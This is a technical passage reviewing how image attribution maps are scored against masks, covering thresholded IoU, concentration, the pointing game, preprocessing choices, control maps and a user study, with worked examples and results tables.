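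Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, examined the effect on attribution maps directly. Aksoy used 500 test images from HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, with the outline of each lesion as the mask. The network classified lesions as melanoma or not, with 91.75% accuracy on the full test set. Aksoy rescaled each map from 0 to 1 and computed the IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. The seven methods were Grad-CAM, LIME, four versions of integrated gradients, and XRAI, which applies integrated gradients to whole regions of the image.

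| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
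| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, so its rank in a paper that used only one of these thresholds would depend on which one was chosen.

The study's headline claim is that the threshold can change rankings by more than 200 percentage points, but that figure comes from one method's scores, not from rankings. The area under the curve for plain integrated gradients is 33% lower than its IoU at 0.3 and 203% higher than its IoU at 0.7, a difference of about 236 points. The difference is so large mainly because the IoU at 0.7 is close to zero. Plain integrated gradients ranked last at all three thresholds.

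Aksoy proposes the area under the curve of IoU against threshold as a score that doesn't depend on one threshold. The curve runs only from 0.05 to 0.95, so a perfect map scores 0.9 instead of 1. LIME has the same IoU at every threshold, and the shortened range makes its area exactly 10% lower than that IoU, a difference Aksoy reports as statistically significant. Identical scores at every threshold suggest that LIME's rescaled maps contained only zeros and ones. Aksoy attributes the constant IoU to LIME's use of superpixels, but superpixels with several different values would give different scores at different thresholds.

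The area under the curve avoids the choice of a single threshold but still depends on how the map's values are scaled. Suppose one pixel of the relevant box has a value of 1, the other 99 have 0.8, and the background has 0. The IoU is 1 up to a threshold of 0.8 and 0.01 above it, so the area is about 0.75. Squaring all the values lowers the 0.8 to 0.64 and the area to about 0.59, although the order of the pixels hasn't changed. The score thus favours maps that are nearly uniform over the shape, such as those from methods that assign one value to a whole region. It also doesn't show that XRAI has a higher IoU than LIME at low thresholds but a lower one at 0.7. Evaluators who use the area should publish the curve with it.

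The area also depends on the size of the mask. Grad-CAM's score rises from 0.046 on the smallest third of lesions to 0.171 on the largest, and XRAI's from 0.106 to 0.254. The score expected by chance also rises with lesion size, though Aksoy treats the increase as a property of the methods. The large lesions each cover at least 14% of the image, so keeping the entire image at every threshold would give an area of at least 0.13. Three of the seven methods score below 0.13 on large lesions, including blur integrated gradients at 0.096. As with other photographs, nobody knows which pixels the network used, so these scores don't rank the methods by faithfulness.

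*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* offers another score without a fixed threshold, pixel average precision. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step and records precision (the share of kept pixels that lie in the mask) and recall (the share of the mask's pixels that the map keeps). With top-K, both equal p. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. If the evaluator computes it separately for each image, it depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, so squaring the values has no effect. The method also doesn't receive the size of the mask. But the score ignores how far apart the values are, so the map with 1 on object A and 0.8 on object B would still get a perfect score.

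## Concentration: how much of the attribution lies on the shape

Concentration does take the size of the values into account, because it adds them up:

C = (sum of aᵢ over the pixels in M) / (sum of aᵢ over all pixels)

The made-up map of Kim and colleagues has a value of 1 on each of the relevant object's 247 pixels, 0.8 on each distractor pixel and 0.001 on each background pixel. Their results imply that the distractor covers about 100 pixels. In a 64 by 64 image, the attribution totals 247 + 80 + 3.7, or about 331, so C is 247/331, or 0.75. Raising the distractor's value from 0 to 0.99 would lower C from 0.99 to 0.71 but leave the IoU at 1.

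The evaluator doesn't have to choose a threshold, and multiplying the whole map by 1,000 changes nothing because the factor cancels.

### Several names and three ways to treat negative values

The same ratio has many names besides Kim and colleagues' attribution focus level. Rao and colleagues call it the energy-based pointing game, although it doesn't involve finding the highest pixel. In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues call it soft precision, because precision is the share of what a map highlights that lies inside the mask. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) call it the attribution mass ratio in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, and Arras and colleagues call it relevance mass accuracy.

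Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, report 1 − C instead, as the false positive attribution rate, which can make the same result look quite different. On recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, they replaced the all-zero baseline of integrated gradients with a generated healthy version of each recording, and the rate fell from 0.85 to 0.72. They describe this as a 15% reduction, but C nearly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.28.

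The versions also treat negative values differently. Rao and colleagues set them to zero. Zhang and colleagues, like Bin Zaqy and Bent, take absolute values. Adding up the raw values instead would give a ratio that isn't a share. If the attribution is 3 inside the mask and −1 outside, the ratio would be 3/(3 − 1) = 1.5. With −2.9 outside it would be 30, and with −4 outside it would be −3.

The choice matters even when the values outside the mask are small. Suppose every pixel in a 10 by 10 box has an attribution of 1, half of the background pixels have 0.05, and the other half have −0.05.

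| Treatment of negative values | C for 3 inside and −1 outside | C for the box with background noise |
|---|---|---|
| positive part | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| absolute value | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| raw sum | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The noise cancels in the raw sum, so a map with specks all over the background gets a perfect score. But for a method with completeness, such as integrated gradients, the raw sum inside the mask is the part of the change in the class score that the method attributes to the shape, and the evaluator can report it without normalizing it.

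The choice between the other two treatments depends on what a negative value means. In a signed gradient map, a negative value means only that brightening the pixel would lower the score. The pixel is as relevant as one with a positive value of the same size, so absolute values are suitable. Taking the positive part suits a mask of the evidence for a class, but it discards strong negative attribution on a distractor that has no effect on the score.

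The colour-counting task of AttributionLab has a signed mask, so Zhang and colleagues compare positive attribution with the positive part of the mask, negative attribution with the negative part, and all absolute attribution with the whole mask. The separate scores are needed because the overall score ignores sign. Suppose 100 red pixels should have positive attribution and 98 blue pixels negative, and a map gives every pixel the right magnitude but gives half the pixels of each colour the wrong sign. The overall score is 1, but only 50 of the 99 pixels with positive attribution are red.

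### Faint attribution across the background

A small shape leaves a lot of background, and tiny values add up there. Let the pixels inside the mask have an average attribution of 1 and those outside an average of r, with no negative values. In an image of N pixels, the mask then holds fN of the attribution and the rest of the image holds (1 − f)Nr. N cancels, which leaves

C = f / (f + (1 − f)r)

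C is 0.5 when the two parts are equal, so r must be at most f/(1 − f) for C to be at least 0.5. For a 10 by 10 box in a 64 by 64 image, that limit is 100/3,996, or about 0.025. If a program displays the box as white on a scale of 256 greys, a background at 0.025 gets about level 6, which most people would see as black. A map that looks perfect can therefore have less than half of its attribution on the box.

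| Average outside the mask (r) | C for a 4 by 4 box | C for a 10 by 10 box | C for a 20 by 20 box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 0.025 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Kim and colleagues count C above 0.5 as good performance. When they repeated their tests with photographs of baseball stadiums behind the letters and boxes, C in each method's worst bucket was far below 0.5, even under the simple rules. They put this down to noise from the background, and by the formula for C, a little noise is enough. On the original black images, methods that multiply by the pixel's value automatically had an r of zero outside the objects. They lose that advantage on photographs, so part of the drop may come from faint attribution spread over the whole image rather than from attribution on the wrong object.

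Because C depends on the size of the values, a change that preserves their ranking can still affect C greatly. For example, if a map has the value 1 on the 10 by 10 box and 0.1 elsewhere, squaring every value lowers the background to 0.01 and raises C from 0.20 to 0.71.

### Shapes of different size

Within each row of the table, the maps are equally good in the sense that shape pixels are brighter than background pixels by the same factor, yet their scores differ by up to a factor of about 25. Comparing raw scores across datasets or shapes of different sizes is therefore a poor way to judge a method. For example, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline put 8% of its attribution in the annotated region on the chest X-rays of Geiger and colleagues and 35% on their brain scans. We can't tell from these numbers which images the method did better on, because the regions may cover very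 different areas.

One correction is to divide by the score of a map with the same value everywhere, which is f. C/f then states how many times more attribution the shape gets than its area would give it. But its highest possible value is 1/f, which is 41 for the 10 by 10 box and 256 for the 4 by 4 box. At r = 0.05, C/f is 7 for the 20 by 20 box, 14 for the 10 by 10 box and 19 for the 4 by 4 box, so it now favours small shapes. The evaluator can remove this effect by solving the formula for 1/r, the average inside the mask divided by the average outside:

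1/r = C(1 − f) / ((1 − C)f)

This gives 20 for all three boxes, though it becomes infinite when nothing lies outside the mask.

None of these corrections helps with blur. Suppose a method spreads its attribution evenly over the shape and a 3-pixel margin on every side.

| Box | C | C/f | 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 0.16 | 41 | 49 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.39 | 16 | 26 |
| 20 by 20 | 0.59 | 6 | 13 |

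The method makes the same error each time, but the small box has the lowest C and the highest values of both corrected scores. It's safer to compare methods on shapes of one size, or to report each size separately.

Bin Zaqy and Bent avoid the problem by drawing images in which the relevant and irrelevant regions each take up half. Their networks output a vector, and a fixed last step keeps its direction as the prediction and discards its length. One half of the 64 by 64 image determines the direction and the other half only the length, with a separate branch of the network processing each. No pixel in the second half can affect the prediction, so any attribution there is an error.

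Chance is 0.5 in this design, which is what a uniform grey map would score. Grad-CAM, computed so that it counts changes in the vector's length, scored 0.281 on directions in three dimensions, so it put 72% of its attribution on pixels that couldn't matter. A version that counts only changes in direction scored above 0.999 on the same task. The test used just 30 images, but that is enough to show a difference this large. A fixed pass mark would mean very different things across tasks, because scoring 0.5 on the 10 by 10 box takes a map that is 40 times brighter on the shape than on its surroundings.

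### One bright pixel, and soft recall

C also has the opposite fault. Like the pointing game, it doesn't depend on how much of the shape the map covers, so a map with all its attribution on one pixel of the 10 by 10 box scores 1.

Rao and colleagues count this as an advantage. They train networks on photographs with an added penalty that pushes the attribution into a box around the object, and the box also contains some background. A penalty that favours even attribution over the whole box, as some earlier work used, pushes the network to use that background too. Maximising C lets the network rely on any features inside the box. For the same reason, C doesn't penalise a faithful map that covers only part of the shape.

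If the evaluator knows that every pixel of the mask matters, coverage becomes a fair demand. The colour-counting network has hand-set weights that guarantee this, so Zhang and colleagues can add a second score. With gᵢ = 1 for pixels in the mask and 0 for the others, the two are

soft precision = Σ|aᵢgᵢ| / Σ|aᵢ|

soft recall = Σ|aᵢgᵢ| / Σ|gᵢ|

Soft precision is C with absolute values. Soft recall divides the same attribution by the number of pixels in the mask. They combine the two in the F1 score, which is

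F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2Σ|aᵢgᵢ| / (Σ|aᵢ| + Σ|gᵢ|)

The map with one pixel of value 1 has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.01 and an F1 score of 0.02. A map with a value of 1 on the whole box and 0 elsewhere scores 1 on all three.

Zhang and colleagues require an F1 score of 0.5 for a pass. For a map of only zeros and ones, F1 equals 2 · IoU/(1 + IoU), so this threshold corresponds to an IoU of 0.33, which is more lenient than the usual 0.5.

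Multiplying a map by a constant changes its recall but not its precision. If all values in the box were 5, recall would be 5, which makes no sense for a share. Zhang and colleagues therefore scale each map to lie between −1 and 1. Recall then depends on the map's most extreme pixel. Suppose every pixel in the box is 1 and one stray background pixel is 10. Dividing by 10 leaves the box at 0.1, so recall falls from 1 to 0.1. Precision is still 0.91, but that one pixel lowers the F1 of a nearly perfect map to 0.18.

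Geiger and colleagues guard against such outliers by lowering every value above the 99.9th percentile to that percentile before they compute any score. In a 64 by 64 image, this affects about four pixels. The cap would bring the stray pixel down to 1 and F1 back up to almost 1. But on the map with a single bright pixel, the 99.9th percentile is zero, so the cap would set the whole map to zero.

Zhang and colleagues also smooth the mask when they test methods with blurry maps, such as Grad-CAM, so gᵢ can lie between 0 and 1. With the formulas above, even a map identical to the smoothed mask then scores less than 1, so scores against smoothed and sharp masks aren't comparable. For example, if half of the mask's pixels have a value of 1 and half have a value of 0.5, such a map has a precision and a recall of (1 + 0.25)/(1 + 0.5), or 0.83.

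### Separating distractors from the background

A low C doesn't show where the rest of the attribution went. Kim and colleagues therefore compute C for two sets of objects. The primary focus level is C for the objects the map should highlight, and the secondary focus level is C for those it should not. In their made-up map, these are 0.75 and 0.24, which leaves 0.01 for the background.

Kim and colleagues call a result a success when the primary level is above 0.5, and a failure when the secondary level is higher than the primary level. If no value in the map is negative, the two levels add up to at most 1, so a result can't be both. Levels of 0.3 and 0.1 are neither, with the remaining 0.6 on the background. If the map has negative values, a result can meet both conditions, because levels of 0.9 and 1.2 are possible when the background total is −1.1.

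As Kim and colleagues added more objects to the image, the primary level fell and the secondary level rose, although the label rule stayed the same. But IoU hardly changed, because top-K thresholding cuts off weaker attribution on the other objects.

The remainder can include attribution on a shape as well as on the black background. Under the rule "both boxes present", neither level covers a box that appears alone, so attribution on that box counts toward the remainder.

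Both levels also depend on the size of the objects. Suppose the small box is relevant and has an attribution of 1 on each of its 16 pixels, while the large box is a distractor with 0.2 on each of its 100 pixels. The primary level is 16/36, or 0.44, and the secondary level is 0.56. This counts as a failure, even though every relevant pixel has five times as much attribution as any distractor pixel.

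With the roles reversed, a map with no information can pass. If it puts the same value on all 146 white pixels of the two boxes and the letter, its primary level is 100/146, or 0.68. Evaluators can catch both cases by also reporting the average attribution per pixel for each object. These averages are 1 and 0.2 in the first example and all equal in the second.

Under "both boxes present", the map that fills the large box and leaves the small one dark does even better on concentration than on IoU. Its primary level is 1 and its soft recall is 0.86, so only a separate soft recall for the small box, which is zero, shows that the map misses that box.

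### Concentration without a mask

Some papers use "concentration" for a property of the map alone. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) present an attribution method for video classifiers that divides a video into cells in space and time and gives each a value. They report the smallest share of cells that holds at least half of the total absolute attribution. A smaller share means a more concentrated map. On three video datasets, half of the attribution lay in 1.9 to 2.8% of the cells for their method and in 6.6 to 8.6% for MambaLRP, a version of LRP for the same kind of network.

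If a map has the same value everywhere, it takes 50% of the cells to hold half of the total attribution. If the values are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest share of cells q that holds half satisfies 1 − (1 − q)² = 1/2, which gives 29.3%. Trędowicz and colleagues report this number for their random control.

Entropy and the Gini coefficient are other ways to measure the same property. For entropy, the evaluator divides each absolute value by the total to get shares pᵢ and computes H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The exponential of H is an effective number of pixels, which equals k when k pixels share the attribution equally and the rest have none. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all pixels have the same value and is close to 1 when one pixel has all the attribution. For a map with one value on a region and a lower value elsewhere, the Gini coefficient equals the region's share of the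 attribution minus its share of the area. If the region is the mask, this is C − f.

The table compares these measures with C on a 64 by 64 image in which a 10 by 10 box is relevant.

| Map | C | Smallest share of pixels with half the attribution | Effective number of pixels | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even on the box, zero elsewhere | 1 | 1.2% | 100 | 0.976 |
| even on a distractor of the same size, zero elsewhere | 0 | 1.2% | 100 | 0.976 |
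| one pixel of the box | 1 | 0.02% | 1 | 0.9998 |
| 1 on the box, 0.025 elsewhere | 0.50 | 2.4% | 1,264 | 0.476 |
| the same value everywhere | 0.02 | 50% | 4,096 | 0 |

The first two maps differ only in which object they highlight, and C is the only measure that differs between them. A lower or higher value isn't better in itself, because the right effective number of pixels depends on what the network uses. It is 100 if the network uses the whole box and 36 if it uses only an outline one pixel thick. If the network uses half of the image, the most concentrated map must be wrong.

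A method can also produce concentrated maps by design. READ shrinks the value of any cell on which the network's layers disagree, and Trędowicz and colleagues say that this shrinking, together with dropping the weaker channels, makes the maps sparse. Weakening the shrinking generally improved results on a test that masks the highest-ranked cells. On another test, which removes cells from the input, weakening it improved the ranking of whole frames but worsened the ranking of cells.

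They state that concentration doesn't establish faithfulness, and their other results support this. READ's maps were more concentrated on every dataset, but MambaLRP did better on all three datasets and at all three network sizes when the masking test ranked all the cells of a video together. On 300 videos with boxes around the hands and objects, the mask-based ratio and the pointing game also gave opposite rankings of the two methods. With the medium-sized network, READ put 86% of its positive attribution inside the boxes and MambaLRP 81%, but the highest-scoring cell of a frame lay inside a box 81% of the time for READ and 90% for MambaLRP. Random maps had 49% of their attribution inside the boxes, so the highest possible C/f was only about 2.

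## How preparation, controls and the choice of score change a ranking

READ and MambaLRP can each win on a different score even if neither score is faulty, because the scores measure different things. Five made-up maps of a 10 by 10 image show how much the results can differ. The mask is a 4 by 4 square covering 16 of the 100 pixels, and IoU is computed from the 16 highest-valued pixels of each map.

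| Map | Inside the mask | Outside the mask | Pointing game | IoU | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spike | one pixel at 10, the rest at 0 | all at 1 | hit | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| stray pixel | all at 1 | one pixel at 2, the rest at 0 | miss | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| partial | four pixels at 1, the rest at 0 | all at 0 | hit | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| hazy | all at 1 | all at 0.5 | hit | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| uniform | all at 1 | all at 1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

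The uniform map scores at chance on all three scores if the evaluator picks one of its tied pixels at random. It gets a hit in the pointing game under the lenient tie rule, which accepts any tied pixel in the mask. The partial map has an IoU of 0.25 if the evaluator keeps only its four positive pixels, and about 0.21 if the evaluator fills the other twelve places with randomly chosen zero-valued pixels.

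The hazy map has the best IoU and the partial map has the best concentration. The spike map ties with both in the pointing game but falls below the uniform map on the other two scores. The pointing game checks whether the brightest pixel is on the shape. IoU measures how closely the 16 highest pixels match the shape, and concentration measures how much of the map's credit goes to the shape.

None of these scores shows which map is faithful, because that depends on which pixels the network uses. If it uses only those four pixels of the square, the partial map may be exactly right.

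The ranking of real methods also changes with the score. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the authors' own method has the highest concentration on the vision transformer, 0.711, while KernelSHAP, which leads the pointing game under the lenient tie rule, reaches only 0.565. The authors tried 2,021 settings across all methods on 50 validation photographs and chose for each method the setting with the best combined rank on three mask-based scores. Compared with the standard LRP rule that their method generalises, the chosen setting raised concentration on the test photographs from 0.509 to 0.711, but it worsened a deletion score from 6.97 to 7.48, where lower is better. Tuning a method to a mask can therefore make its map a poorer guide to the pixels that affect the output.

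### Preparing the map

Between the raw output of an attribution method and the score there are usually several processing steps, and each can change the result.

A colour image has three attribution values per pixel, which the evaluator has to merge. Suppose one pixel has the values 3, −3 and 0 for red, green and blue, and another has 1, 1 and 1. Adding them gives 0 and 3, so the second pixel ranks higher. Adding absolute values gives 6 and 3, and taking the largest absolute value gives 3 and 1, so the first pixel ranks higher either way. The merging method matters for any network that compares colours. If the network's output rises with red and falls equally with green, the gradient at each relevant pixel is (1, −1, 0), and a summed map is zero at those pixels.

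For integrated gradients, summing the three values is the natural choice because they are parts of one total. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which attributes predictions to both spectral channels and locations, also sums signed values over the channels. It then averages the IoU over several thresholds.

Coarse maps need upsampling, and the result depends on whether negative values are set to zero before or after it. Suppose two neighbouring cells have values of 3 and −3, and linear interpolation fills in the pixels between them. If negative values are removed first, the pixel values fall from 3 to 0 across the whole gap, whereas if they are removed afterwards, the values reach 0 halfway and the gap holds half as much positive attribution. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) removes negative values, upsamples, and then divides each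 map by its total. Dividing by the total doesn't change any of the three scores for a single image.

Upsampling can also add errors that don't come from the saliency method. In the DiFull setting, each photograph in a grid has its own disconnected classifier, so the gradient of one classifier's output is exactly zero in the other cells. Rao and colleagues still found slightly imperfect scores for gradient methods at deeper layers, which they attribute to upsampling the coarse map across cell borders.

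Clipping outliers mostly affects the pointing game. If the evaluator lowers the highest pixel of each map to the second-highest value, 17 pixels in the stray-pixel map tie at 1. Of these, 16 lie in the mask, so a random draw among them gives a hit 94% of the time instead of never. In the spike map, 85 pixels tie and only one lies in the mask, so a certain hit becomes a 1% chance. The result can also depend on how the software computes percentiles. Many programs interpolate, which would put the 99th percentile of the stray-pixel map at 1.01 instead of 1. Clipping at that value would leave the stray pixel highest, and the map would still miss.

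Removing low values mostly affects concentration. Setting every value up to 0.5 to zero raises the hazy map's concentration from 0.28 to 1.00 and doesn't change its other scores. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, using maps for a network that detects AI-generated and AI-edited photographs. For display, they removed the faint background with a floor at the 80th percentile. This raised concentration from 0.278 to 0.476 but lowered pixel average precision, which depends on the ranking of all the pixels, from 0.486 to 0.434.

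### Blurring

Blurring can raise one score and lower another on the same map. Suppose the evaluator replaces every value with the average of the 3 by 3 pixels around it, and the stray pixel lies well away from the square and the image border. Its value falls from 2 to 0.22, while the four pixels in the middle of the square stay at 1. The pointing game result therefore changes from a miss to a hit, and the IoU rises from 0.88 to 1.00. But the blur also moves some of the square's attribution outside it, so concentration drops from 0.89 to 0.62. The spike map's IoU rises even more, from 0.03 to 0.39, if the spike is one of the four middle pixels, because the blur spreads it over nine pixels of the square.

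For signed maps, the effect depends on whether the evaluator blurs before or after removing the signs. Take a grid of four photographs and a map for the class in one cell. In the correct cell, half the pixels have a value of 3 and half −2, finely mixed. In the other three cells, half have 2 and half −3. The evaluator could prepare this map in three ways:

| Preparation | Average in the correct cell | Average in each other cell | Concentration |
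|---|---|---|---|
| absolute values, with or without blur | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| positive values only, no blur | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| blur first, then positive values only | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |

Chance is 0.25, so the same map can look worthless or perfect. (The last row ignores the narrow zone where the blur crosses a border.)

Rao and colleagues found that smoothing had a large effect on real networks. Without smoothing, the maps of integrated gradients at the input layer had almost as much positive attribution outside the correct cell as chance would predict. Grad-CAM at the last layer did much better. They smoothed the integrated gradients maps with Gaussian kernels of increasing size. On VGG11, a convolutional network, the largest kernel, 257 pixels wide, put integrated gradients ahead of Grad-CAM. This kernel is wider than each 224-pixel photograph in the grid, although its weights are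 concentrated near the centre.

Smoothing also made the two methods more likely to succeed and fail on the same images. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.34 without smoothing, 0.80 with a kernel of 129 pixels and 0.71 with the largest kernel.

Rao and colleagues suggest that smoothing adds up the contributions in a neighbourhood. In a ReLU network, input times gradient gives each pixel's exact contribution to the network's output score, apart from bias terms. If the network responds to small regions, positive and negative contributions within such a region cancel, and their sum is close to the network's local response. A smoothed map can therefore describe regions well even if the individual pixels in the unsmoothed map look like noise.

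The benefit of smoothing depended on the network. On ResNet-18, it still helped integrated gradients but hardly helped input times gradient. Rao and colleagues suspected the cause was batch normalisation, which recentres the values passed between layers and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they added this step to VGG11, smoothing no longer consistently improved input times gradient. Blurring all maps by the same amount may therefore favour some methods and networks over others.

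Their kernels are also far too wide for most shape tasks. Scaled down to a 64-pixel image, the 129-pixel kernel would be about 18 pixels wide, enough to cover the whole 10 by 10 box and often a distractor next to it. *FAME* (2026) illustrates the same trade-off with maps for a face recognition network. A small blur leaves them speckled, a moderate one shows the nose, mouth and cheeks, and a large one highlights nearly the whole face. However, the paper compares maps for only one face, and only by eye. It is better to choose the kernel on separate validation images and also publish the scores without blur.

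For brain scans, *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes absolute values, smooths them, scales each map by its 99th percentile and caps it there. It also enlarges the masks by 2 millimetres before computing concentration. The smoothing is meant to soften the penalty for attribution just outside the mask. But it also spreads attribution from inside the mask to outside, which lowers the score, as the stray-pixel map shows. The larger mask compensates for this. Adding a one-pixel margin to the 4 by 4 square returns the blurred stray-pixel map's score to 0.89. The margin also raises the uniform map's score from 0.16 to 0.36, so scores with and without it aren't comparable unless the new chance level is reported.

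### Control maps

With so many steps, a formula for the chance score no longer covers the whole procedure. The evaluator can instead put maps known to be worthless through the same steps and score them like any other map.

| Control | What a high score for it reveals |
|---|---|
| random values | a large mask or a generous tolerance |
| the same value everywhere | a tie rule that favours flat maps |
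| a fixed blob in the centre | relevant objects that tend to lie in the middle |
| an edge detector | relevant objects with more or stronger edges than the rest of the image |
| the same method on an untrained network | image structure that reaches the map whatever the network has learned |

A synthetic task removes only some of these advantages. TextBox places its objects at random, but each object has to fit inside the image, so the 10 by 10 box covers a pixel in the middle more often than one in a corner. A map that always peaks in the middle hits the box on 3.3% of images, compared with 2.4% for a random map.

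The edge detector benefits much more. If it marks the outermost pixels of every white object, it marks 36 pixels of the large box, 12 of the small box and all 30 of a thin letter. Its concentration on the large box is then 36/78, or 0.46, just below the pass mark of 0.5 that Kim and colleagues use. Without the letter, it is 36/48, or 0.75. An attribution method that only finds edges could therefore pass on some of the images.

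Kuturin and colleagues show how strong such controls can be on photographs. They compared fifteen methods with a random map, a central blob and an edge detector on 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region. The mask was the region the tool had been asked to change. In a deletion test, they also blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how much further the detector's score fell than when they did the same with a random map.

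| Map | Pointing game | Pixel average precision | Concentration | Deletion test, lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random values | 0.075 | 0.170 | 0.168 | – |
| central blob | 0.560 | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.037 (interval includes 0) |
| edge detector | 0.650 | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.015 (interval includes 0) |
| occlusion | 0.605 | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.176 |
| combined region map | 0.440 | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.155 |
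| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.197 | 0.226 | 0.128 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.205 | 0.183 | 0.161 | −0.002 (interval includes 0) |

In the pointing game, the edge detector beat every method that produced a usable map on all 200 photographs, although it ignores the network. By average precision, the authors' combined region map was level with the central blob. Only concentration ranked several methods above all three controls, with occlusion first. The deletion test separated the methods from the controls more clearly, but it favoured occlusion, which computes its map with the same kind of blur.

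The controls show that a pointing score of 0.6 on these photographs is no evidence of faithfulness, but the results don't prove that the attribution maps were bad. The detector may respond to traces outside the requested region, since one of the editing tools typically made about a third of its changes there. The detector also classified 125 of the 200 edited photographs as real, and it is unclear what a map of evidence for an edit should show in those cases.

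A control can expose a problem in the evaluation itself. The random map's concentration of 0.168 implies that the masks cover about 17% of the image on average, so its highest pixel should fall inside the mask about 17% of the time. It did so in only 7.5% of 200 images, which is about 3.5 standard errors too low. One possible cause is a fixed random seed that gives every image the same noise, and so the same highest pixel.

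Trędowicz and colleagues got a similar result when they scored a fixed central map on their 300 videos with boxes. For the small network, the results were:

| Map | Pointing game | IoU | Insertion score minus deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| random values | 0.44 | 0.19 | −0.031 |
| fixed centre | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.101 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.281 |
| integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.205 |
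| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.451 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.364 |

By IoU, the fixed central map beats integrated gradients and Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and trails READ by only 0.01. In the last column, which comes from a larger set of videos in the same collection and uses rankings made within each frame, it falls far behind all four methods. The boxes tend to lie near the centre of the frame, so a random map, which READ beats by 0.14, is too weak a comparison for IoU here.

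When Trędowicz and colleagues test timing, they report that the same central map picks a frame in the annotated step only 7.3% of the time. The map's values are the same in every frame, so all frames tie for the highest. The step fills about half of each clip on average, so choosing among the tied frames at random would land in it about half the time. The software probably takes the first tied frame instead, which is seldom part of the step. A uniform control would have revealed this too.

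Unlike the other controls, maps from an untrained network come from the saliency method under study, so they can show whether its scores depend on training. A network with random weights has not learned the label rule, but its map still depends on the image, and on a black background it may still highlight the white objects. If the trained network's maps score no higher, the score reflects the image and the method's design. Trędowicz and colleagues compare the maps directly and find a correlation of at most 0.06 between those from trained and randomised weights, for all four methods. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that some methods keep much more of their structure, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for the paper's own version of LRP on the vision transformer. A low correlation is a minimum requirement, because it shows only that the weights affect the map. In a shape task, the evaluator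 can also compute all three scores for the untrained network.

Kuturin and colleagues require a method to beat the best control, not just the random one. They compute the difference between the method and the control on each image, and accept the method only if the 95% interval of the average difference lies above zero. Their full set has 368 edited photographs of only 217 scenes, and edits of the same scene aren't independent. Resampling whole scenes instead of edited photographs widened the intervals by 5 to 64%. The same problem arises in shape tasks where several images share a layout or a background.

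### Whether high scores help people

Attribution maps are usually for people to look at, so a high score might at least predict that a map is useful to them. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this with 320 lay users in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. About half saw everyday photographs, and the rest saw photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. A ResNet-34, then a standard network, had labelled the photographs. Equal numbers were correctly labelled, wrongly labelled, and altered to make the network fail.

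For each photograph, users saw the network's label and confidence and decided whether the label was right. Some users saw nothing else. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from extremal perturbation (the method of Fong and colleagues), or three similar training images of the predicted class. As a control, another group saw a map from a program that finds conspicuous objects without using the classifier.

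| Shown with the label and confidence | Average accuracy, everyday photographs | Average accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| conspicuous objects | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| three training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday photographs, the three kinds of map didn't differ significantly, so users did about as well with the control as with maps of the classifier. On dog images, users with extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than users without a map.

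Nguyen and colleagues then took the 150 correctly labelled photographs of each kind and scored the Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation maps against boxes drawn by people. They used the pointing game with a tolerance of 15 pixels and IoU with the best threshold for each method. On a third score, a map succeeded if a box around its thresholded area had an IoU above 0.5 with the human-drawn box. For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, the correlation with users' accuracy was 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for IoU and 0.15 for the third score. In every other case it was between −0.12 and 0.07, and chance alone often produces correlations of that size with 150 photographs. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

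The correlation can't show whether maps with high scores help people catch errors, which is the main reason to use them, because the network was right on all 150 photographs and users' accuracy was just the share of them who accepted the label. Some photographs had only two users per kind of map, which made the accuracy estimates rough and so weakened any correlation. The calculation also compares images within one method, so it doesn't show whether a method with a higher average score helps more. Nguyen and colleagues had left out the gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because users found their maps too noisy.

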